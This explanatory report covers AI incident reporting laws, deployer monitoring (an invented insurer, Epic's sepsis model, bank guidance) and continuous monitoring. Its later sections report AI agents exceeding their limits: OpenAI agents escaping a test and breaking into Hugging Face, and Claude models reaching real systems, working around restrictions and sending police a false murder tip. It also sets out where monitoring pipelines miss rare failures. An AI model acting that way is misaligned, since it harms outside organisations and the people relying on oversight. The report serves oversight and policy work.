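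The reports serve a similar purpose to pooled monitoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, so it will at least hold the reports from all EU countries together.

The insurer's duty is narrower still, because the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights where other EU law already requires equivalent reports. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples from financial services. A premium tool that overcharges one ethnic group would probably qualify, but the insurer would have to compare groups to discover the breach.

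After making a report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who want to repair the system straight away should therefore contact the authorities first and keep a copy of the faulty set-up.

### When the EU duties begin

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

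The official text postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since August 2026. They probably have no practical effect yet, because they concern only high-risk systems and the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that define those systems.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider can go on selling further units of an unchanged one. Many tools could therefore remain exempt from the logging requirements for years. The exemption is less clear when a provider keeps a tool but replaces the language model inside it, as providers often do. The answer may depend on how much the new model changes the tool's behaviour.

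Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the official text, that date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a public body that buys a new high-risk system in 2028 may not have until 2030 to comply.

Most AI in machinery no longer falls under the high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to add equivalent duties, including those on logs, monitoring and incident reports, to the separate rules for machinery.

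### Reports from developers of the most powerful models

A second group of laws applies to the companies that build AI models. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes California's SB 53 as unusual because it regulates developers rather than the businesses that use their models. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU has also had duties for developers of "general-purpose models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models.

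| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as injury, death or dangerous deception outside an evaluation | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | DIGIT, a state office that the act created |
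| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The source for the New York deadline is The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the source for the two European periods is The Next Web. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find incidents that a developer should have reported but did not.

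The Commission published a template for reports on general-purpose models in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though a claimant's lawyer may still be interested in the facts it contains.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law uses the wrong criteria to catch many failures. It covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, but the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is used. Developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens to their models after others download them. Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including deployers, and they point out that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

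The insurer's September update shows how much these laws leave out. A frontier developer changed its model, and the insurer's wrong claim decisions doubled. California would not require the developer to report this, because nobody died or was injured and no model deceived its developers. The insurer would not have to report it either, because it is not a developer. If the same update affected 500 companies, the total harm would be large, but each error would still be far below the reporting threshold.

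### Serious incidents below the threshold

These laws also do not require reports of some much larger failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack, but California did not require a report. Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

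The way lawmakers wrote SB 53 explains this. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill restricted some types of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that companies have to report hacks only when physical harm occurs. (New York's bill at that time also covered hacks with only the potential for serious harm, but the state later amended it.) The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophe. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, it starts at 50 people dead or injured, or $1 billion in damage.

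The Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold by saying that the state did not intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That defence is weak in this case, where a developer lost control of its own agents and they entered another company's servers, although it is reasonable to exclude minor breaches that would make important reports harder to find. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. If the state has received no reports, it can't tell whether developers had no incidents to report or failed to report them.

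OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Kara for the research organisation GovAI. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with one another. OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation that took place. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, and that they agreed not to assess its response.

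Kara mainly proposes making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. Kara also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to identify whose agent took an action. For example, the owner of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over would have had little chance of working out where 18,000 posts came from.

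The brief proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report from some penalties, to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour needs careful limits, because a company could otherwise report a failure mainly to escape punishment for negligence. Under the brief's last recommendation, developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that they made them.

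A law that covers near misses needs a threshold for which ones count. The worst plausible harm, which the insurer uses to decide who hears about a case, would be a better threshold than the harm so far. But it is easier to dispute, and a developer with commercial reasons to keep quiet would make the first estimate.

### What regulators can count in cars and medical devices

Two US sectors had reporting duties before the laws on frontier models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. A company must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Under a 2025 revision, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones in a monthly report.

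This duty is easier to apply than the EU's. A crash is hard to overlook, and the company must report it regardless of fault, so nobody has to show first that the software caused it. The regulator can count crashes by company, place and severity, and notice when cars with the same software hit the same kind of obstacle in different cities.

As with the AI Incident Database, the counts can't be converted into rates because the reports don't include how far the vehicles drove. A company with twice as many crashes as another may have driven ten times as far. The reports also exclude failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car running a red light without hitting anyone.

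The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This kind of compulsory near-miss reporting has existed for decades, and Kara proposes it for AI developers. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too.

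The FDA can therefore count known injuries and recognised malfunctions for each device but, like the vehicle regulator, it does not know how often each device is used. Malfunctions are also harder to recognise in AI than in a pump. A program advertised as finding 95% of strokes on brain scans is expected to miss one in 20, so a doctor who notices a miss has no reason to call it a malfunction, even if drift has doubled the number of misses.

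Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves most reports on AI medical devices to the existing device rules and requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. The US has no equivalent of either regulator's collection that covers AI in general. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the non-profit Future Society and several research groups want a national AI incident database.

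### What public records show about compliance

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined whether organisations already do what such laws require. It used automated analysis, based largely on keywords, to look for signs of compliance in published reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Where the duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of such a report.

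These figures do not show that anyone broke the law. Article 72 had no practical effect for almost the whole period, many of the incidents happened outside the EU, and many of the systems would not be high-risk. News articles also rarely mention a company's monitoring plan, even when one exists. The researchers say their coding does not replace a legal assessment, and they want future work to check it against expert judgement.

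The study found full or partial compliance with Article 72 in 21 of the 24 incidents (87.5%) detected by a company's own monitoring, compared with about 24 of the 456 (5.3%) found by journalists, users or other outsiders.

Most of this gap could come from how the study defined compliance. It used monitoring keywords in the reports and the method of detection to decide whether an incident showed evidence of monitoring. An incident found by internal monitoring was therefore more likely to count as monitored. The study reports that chance would almost never produce such a gap (p < 0.001), but this doesn't rule out the definition as the cause. The test assumes that the two things it compares could have been unrelated, and here one is part of the definition of the other.

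The same study also compared the two groups on NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework, where the coding included recalls, public statements and other responses. The gap was much smaller (95.8% against 58.1%). This comparison is less circular, although it also counts monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

The database also doesn't show how often monitoring works. Outsiders found 95% of the incidents in it, but failures that companies find and fix quietly seldom become public. If only one in 200 of those failures reached the database, while every failure found by outsiders did, the 24 internal cases would represent 4,800, and companies would have found 91% of all failures themselves. Nobody knows the real ratio. Public reports are better evidence of things outsiders can see, such as whether an organisation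 recalled, suspended or removed a system, which happened after 57.5% of incidents.

Companies rarely describe specific AI incidents in their filings with securities regulators, even though they face penalties for misleading investors. Chincholikar and Chawla looked at 307 AI incidents and found only four that companies had specifically described in their filings. General warnings that AI may produce errors are far more common, but investors can't learn from them which system failed or how often. National Law Review reports that the share of companies disclosing AI-related risks rose from 12% to 72% in two years.

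The low number may reflect how few AI failures companies have to disclose, rather than concealment. US-listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material" (important to a reasonable investor). The rule covers an AI failure only if it is also a cybersecurity incident. Twenty extra wrong decisions a week could leave a customer without cover for a hospital bill without affecting the insurer's share price, so investors might not consider them important.

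## Who should be responsible when many teams share one system?

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but each organisation decides which of its departments does the work. The invented insurer has to decide this for its claims tool. Engineers maintain the tool, 20 claims teams use it and lawyers defend its refusals. Each group sees only part of what goes wrong. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem between companies, where cloud providers, partner firms and application developers may each hold only some of the signs of an incident.

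### What each department can see

The table shows what each group at the insurer could have noticed after the faulty update of 7 September.

| Group | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The new model version, the text the model received | Whether a refusal was right under the policy |
| Operations | Outages, slow responses, missing log entries | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
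| Security | Unusual logins, hidden instructions in documents | Mistakes that involve no attacker |
| Legal | Appeals, threats to sue, reporting deadlines | Errors that no customer contests |
| Claims department | Overturned decisions, unexpected payouts, changes in policy wording | The same fault in other departments' tools |
| Front-line handlers | The customer's file, odd drafts, colleagues' workarounds | How often other teams correct the same mistake |

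A handler could have noticed within days that the tool was ignoring an amendment, but would probably have taken it for a one-off error. An engineer could have seen the model update but had no reason to think it had done any harm. Someone who knew both facts would have suspected the update weeks before the first appeal.

### Three ways to divide the work

Each team can monitor its own use of the system, or a central group can monitor everything. In a federated arrangement, teams monitor locally and record what they find under a common schema (an agreed set of fields and definitions), and a central group analyses the pooled records.

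| | Each team alone | Central group | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the inventory of systems | Nobody has a complete one | Central group | Central group, with entries that teams keep up to date |
| Who knows the context | The team | The team, but the analysts have to ask | The team, which adds it to the records |
| Who may switch the system off | Each team, for its own work | Central group | Each team for its own work, the central group for everyone |
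| How it fails | Every team mistakes a shared fault for bad luck | Analysts misread local events or act too late | Teams fill in fields differently, or everyone expects somebody else to act |

Suppose the travel team's refusals triple in a week. A central analyst might suspend the tool, although any travel handler could have explained that an airline had gone bankrupt and that the cheapest policies exclude bankruptcies. Under a federated arrangement, the records would include the handlers' explanation. But if the analyst found a real fault and emailed all 20 managers, each might assume that another was dealing with it.

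The inventory should list every AI system in use, with its owner, provider, model version, any local settings and the person authorised to stop it. When a provider reports a fault in a model, staff can look up which tools depend on it. Without an inventory, they have to ask around and will probably miss any tool that a team bought itself on a company credit card.

The federated arrangement is the best choice for an organisation with many teams on one model, because pooled counts reveal small increases in errors and the people who understand the cases still do the first check. The evidence for this is indirect. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as a question that practitioners have not settled. One participant in their workshops complained that metrics are calculated differently for different uses of AI, which prevents the organisation from building shared monitoring tools. The insurer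 should therefore agree on metric definitions before it buys any software.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use health record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a program that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which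 only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 involved patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

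Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by predicting what doctors already suspect. Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

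Many hospitals had not established this themselves. The vendor's figures probably looked like ample evidence. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they were based on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. A local test would have required analysts, a definition of sepsis that doctors accepted and many months of records. Daily use didn't reveal the problem either, because nurses notice false alarms but get no alert for patients the model misses. Some hospitals may have run tests that they never published.

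Later studies showed that a sepsis model's performance at one hospital is a poor guide to its performance at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, where performance varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

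Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They compared the sites at the score threshold where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

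| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, though most of its alerts were still false. The third column is a strong argument against purely central control. If one office had set the alert level at 37 for every site, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan. Setting it at 14 would have given Emory's staff far more false alarms.

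The study is a good example of federated monitoring. Each site analysed its own patients with the same definitions and methods, and the researchers combined the results without moving patient data between sites. They also found that the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, a weakness that laboratory staff are well placed to notice. Because of it, the study had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, compared with 10% of Emory's. The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

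By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A hospital's inventory therefore has to record the version. It should also record when the hospital tuned the model and on which patients, because version 2 may behave differently at two hospitals.

### How many hospitals check their models

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their health record systems, according to a federal survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated their models on their own data.

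| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column is the most worrying. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, and in nearly one hospital in five that person did not know whether anyone checked the models after launch. Very few respondents said that nobody checked. Many of the hospitals in the last column may well do some monitoring, but if so, the results don't reach the people who run their systems.

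The survey has limits. About half of hospitals responded, and a hospital that checked a model once counts the same as one that checks every month. The questions covered risk scores and similar predictions, so the answers may not apply to language models.

Money and size make a large difference. Chang and colleagues' breakdown by type of hospital, which appears to count hospitals that check all or most of their models, gives these figures for 2024:

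| Type of check | Independent hospitals | Members of multi-hospital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 38% | 62% |

An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that 61% of hospitals with such models checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are not comparable with the later 82% and 74%, which include hospitals that checked only a few models. Counted that way, the federal figures for 2023 were already 80% and 73%. Hospitals did become more thorough, as the share that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

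According to *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* in Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals were more likely to check for bias if they had higher profit margins, built models themselves or belonged to a health system. Nong, who led the analysis, pointed out that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. These hospitals therefore most need to check models locally, but are the least likely to do so.

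Chang and colleagues also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. A special AI committee was the most common answer (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a more general committee on decision-support software (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Hospitals could give several answers, and 74% did. A quarter named four groups. The researchers did not ask what each group did, so it is unclear whether every group reviewed the models carefully or each relied on the others.

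Hospitals now have more outside guidance. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends standard measures and central governance, partly to avoid duplicated work. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers monitoring after deployment. It is voluntary, so the hospitals that apply will probably be those that already monitor well.

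### What banks do

Banks have had official guidance on such questions for much longer. From 2011, US supervisors expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people other than the developers validate them. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their suppliers relied heavily on that guidance until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

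The Federal Reserve's new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main ideas but is looser. It describes a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. An analyst at the insurer who can prove that the claims tool is faulty would not meet that standard if the head of claims can ignore them. Internal audit has the separate job of checking whether the people who validate models do it properly.

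A bank should also assess the risk of all its models together, including the risk that several depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. The insurer has nearly the same problem with its shared model.

However, the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

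The OCC (2026) filled part of that gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners on "super intelligence", the federal term for AI. The framework bases the strength of controls on what could go wrong more than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may need more supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers language models, but it creates no new requirements and states that it does not imply any duty to add up AI risks across the bank. The April guidance recommends looking at models together but leaves out language models. A bank whose 20 departments rent the same language model therefore has to decide for itself whether to pool their records.

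### Who may stop the system

The OCC's examiners may also ask about this. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists "kill switches" for misbehaving agents among the framework's themes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says staff need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

The hardest part of switching off a shared tool is often finding enough people to do its work. Suppose an insurer uses a tool to draft 2,000 claims decisions a week, and writing a decision by hand takes 20 minutes longer than checking a draft. Switching off the tool would add 667 hours of work a week, enough for about 18 full-time employees. A manager without 18 spare people will hesitate, whatever the rules allow. But if one claim in ten involves a policy amendment, sending only those claims to people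 would add about 67 hours. The insurer should therefore build switches for single types of claim as well as one for the whole tool.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently before choosing one, but the sites depended on the alerts for patient care.

Stopping a system should be easier than restarting it. At the insurer, any handler could reject a draft, any team manager could suspend the tool for that team, and the central group's analyst on duty could suspend it for everyone. Restarting it after a company-wide stop would need approval from both the head of claims, who has to deal with the delays, and the central group, which has seen the evidence. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and if the company punishes people for those, staff will be afraid to suspend the tool when they should.

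### What the contract should say

A deployer can do little of this without help from the provider. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and could not see what outside applications did with their data. Staff can't fix these problems after a failure, so the insurer should address them before it signs a contract.

The first clause should require the provider to give notice of any change to the model, the system prompt, the safety filters or the default settings. If the clause covered only "material" changes, the provider would decide which changes matter and could misjudge them. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to have only a subtle effect. Thirty days' notice would give the insurer time to run its test claims, though the provider could report urgent security repairs afterwards.

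The insurer also needs a period when both versions are available. After the four health systems in the 2026 study moved their alerts to the new sepsis model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. This let the researchers compare the two versions on the same patients.

Every answer should include the exact model version and a request number. The provider should keep the matching logs for as long as the insurer keeps its own, and release them within a few days when the insurer asks. If the provider can't store the content for privacy reasons, the contract should explicitly require the insurer to keep it.

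The insurer and the provider should report faults to each other. The insurer needs a named contact at the provider who must answer within a fixed time, because an ordinary help desk may treat 20 wrong refusals as 20 unrelated complaints. The provider should warn the insurer when other customers report a similar fault, which it can do without naming them. The contract should give examples of what to report, because participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what companies and their suppliers should tell each other.

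Besides permission to test the model, the insurer needs a right to stop using it without penalty, even temporarily. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider AI-specific contract terms. Mayer Brown's commentary on the OCC framework (2026) notes that its own contract suggestions are not OCC requirements, so a bank can't tell a reluctant provider that its supervisor requires them.

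Large AI providers rarely negotiate with small customers. A small customer can choose a provider whose standard terms include dated versions and a public change log, or buy through a software firm big enough to negotiate.

### Cost, local knowledge and blurred responsibility

A federated arrangement needs a central group, and every team has to learn the same form. The first objection is that this takes too much work, but separate monitoring would take more to find the same faults. It takes about 800 random checks, or 200 hours, to detect a doubling of the error rate. If each of the 20 teams did its own 800 checks, the total would be 4,000 hours, and each team would need eight weeks just to produce 800 drafts. The objection is stronger where teams use unrelated systems, because pooling their errors would reveal little.

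Front-line staff may object that people at head office don't understand their work. The sepsis results support this objection, because the right alert level differed so much between hospitals. A common schema should therefore fix only what the organisation has to compare, such as the definition of an error, the model version and the dates. Teams should keep control of their own alert levels and be able to add fields. Each team could also lend someone to the central group for a few months, which would help the analysts recognise cases like the bankrupt airline.

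The most serious objection to sharing responsibility is that nobody may end up taking it. Hospitals with four accountable groups run this risk, and a federated arrangement can make it worse, because a local team and a central group can each wait for the other to act. The remedy is to name one person for each task, and a deputy for each person. At the insurer, team managers could answer for complete records, the analyst on duty for investigating every alarm, and the head of claims for repairs and for customers who lost money. Rehearsing the response to an old fault will quickly show whether the names are still right. The rehearsal should be repeated because people change jobs and inventories go out of date.

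### What a small organisation can do

A clinic or a ten-person firm can't staff a central group, but it can keep a one-page inventory, name one person who may stop each system, store its logs, and save 50 old cases to rerun whenever a model changes. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* similarly advises smaller banks that a leaner programme can be sound if it is well documented and concentrates on the models with the largest effect. It also warns them about overlapping dependence on the same vendors.

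Small numbers of cases are harder to overcome. Suppose a small hospital has two sepsis cases a week and its model catches 60 of the 100 cases in a year. The true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 70%. If ten such hospitals used the same definitions and shared only their totals, not patient records, they would have 100 cases after five weeks. After a year they would have about 1,000, which would narrow the range to between 57% and 63%. The vendor, a regional association or a nearby university could combine the totals. Each hospital would still need to check its own figures for signs that it differs from the rest.

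## How can organisations move from review after the fact to continuous monitoring?

The insurer learned of the amendment fault from an appeal, a complaint and a monthly audit. All three were reviews after the fact, prompted by a customer's objection or the audit schedule. In continuous monitoring, software examines every run as it happens or soon afterwards, and people deal with what it flags. An organisation can build this up in steps, and many of its systems will not need every step.

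### Seven steps and their costs

| Step | Failures that justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log every run completely | Failures that nobody foresaw and that staff can find only by searching old records | Storage, protection of personal data |
| 2. List where all the logs are, including those that partners hold | Failures in systems that the central group forgot or never knew about | Staff time to keep the list current |
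| 3. Have software review new logs on a schedule | Lasting faults that do a little harm each day, such as wrong refusals | Computing, upkeep of the automated grader |
| 4. Have people review the flags | Failures that software often confuses with normal work | Staff hours |
| 5. Send alerts in real time | Harm that grows by the hour or reaches outsiders | People on call at nights and weekends |
| 6. Stop the system automatically | Harm that is serious, fast and hard to undo | Legitimate work that the stop interrupts |
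| 7. Turn each confirmed failure into a test | Faults that could return with the next model or prompt | Running and updating the tests |

Organisations need to keep logs where they can be found before software can review them. People then need to check the software's alerts before the organisation lets it stop a system, because otherwise it will interrupt a lot of good work.

The insurer's claims tool needs the first four steps and the last. With a nightly review, the software checks a wrong refusal an average of 12 hours after it is made, and the company can still correct the refusal letter long before most customers would appeal.

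The payment agent also needs real-time alerts and automatic stops, because a transfer can leave the account within seconds. Suppose the insurer's software blocks any second payment on the same claim until a person approves it. A needless block costs £10 in staff time. A duplicate payment of £640 costs £320 on average, because the insurer recovers about half the money. Blocking pays for itself if at least about 3% of the blocked payments are real duplicates, since 3% of £320 is about the same as 97% of £10.

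AI developers make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which examines records afterwards, from blocking interventions, which prevent an action.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its own tests, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the model's written reasoning. The company selected cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Among 141,006 runs, it found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Willison, 2026). The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet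 access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner.

The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Nobody had given the reviewer those records, so even a better reviewer would not have found the incident sooner, which is why the table includes the second step.

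Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests outside cybersecurity and sub-agent logs. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

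On 18 July, a small Claude model doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later and four weeks after announcing wider monitoring. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a police filter had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department still called the delay "unacceptable".

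Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases in which models submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions. The company considers these much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal effects. The instructions for the task that led to the police tip prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms, so a monitor that checked only for broken instructions could have missed the tip.

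An official at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents "immediately", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). However, most of the delay in this case was in detection.

### Why rare events need two stages of review

The four incidents came from seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts that Anthropic searched. If a single automated reviewer had read all 481 million and wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would have raised 481,000 false flags. Checking each flag for five minutes would have taken about 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person.

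A first stage that uses little compute greatly reduces this workload. If the second stage still wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts it receives, it raises 9,200 false flags, which take people about 770 hours to review. The true figure would probably be higher, because the first stage has already removed many of the transcripts that are easiest to dismiss.

The drawback is that the second stage never sees what the first stage discards:

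share of failures found = share that passes stage one × share of those that stage two catches

If the first stage passes on 95% of real failures and the second catches 90% of those, the search finds 86% of all failures. Staff could estimate how many the first stage misses by reading a random sample of discarded transcripts, but this works badly when failures are rare. If they read 10,000 of Anthropic's 472 million discarded transcripts and found no failures, the rest could still plausibly contain as many as 140,000.

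Checking whether the search finds failures that the company already knows about is more informative. Anthropic's search found all four, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Staff also knew about these incidents when they designed the search, so it may work less well on unfamiliar ones.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of misuse detection for Anthropic's live service. After each answer, a short added instruction prompts the model to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether the model refused. This takes little computing because the conversation is still in the system's working memory and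 the assessment is short.

With the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 of a million conversations were high-priority, self-assessment would catch about 94 of them but also raise about 10,000 false flags, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be high-priority. The stronger classifier could then check only the flagged conversations instead of the whole million.

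These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both overlook. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so the stronger classifier is not a perfect standard.

### Alert fatigue and dismissed flags

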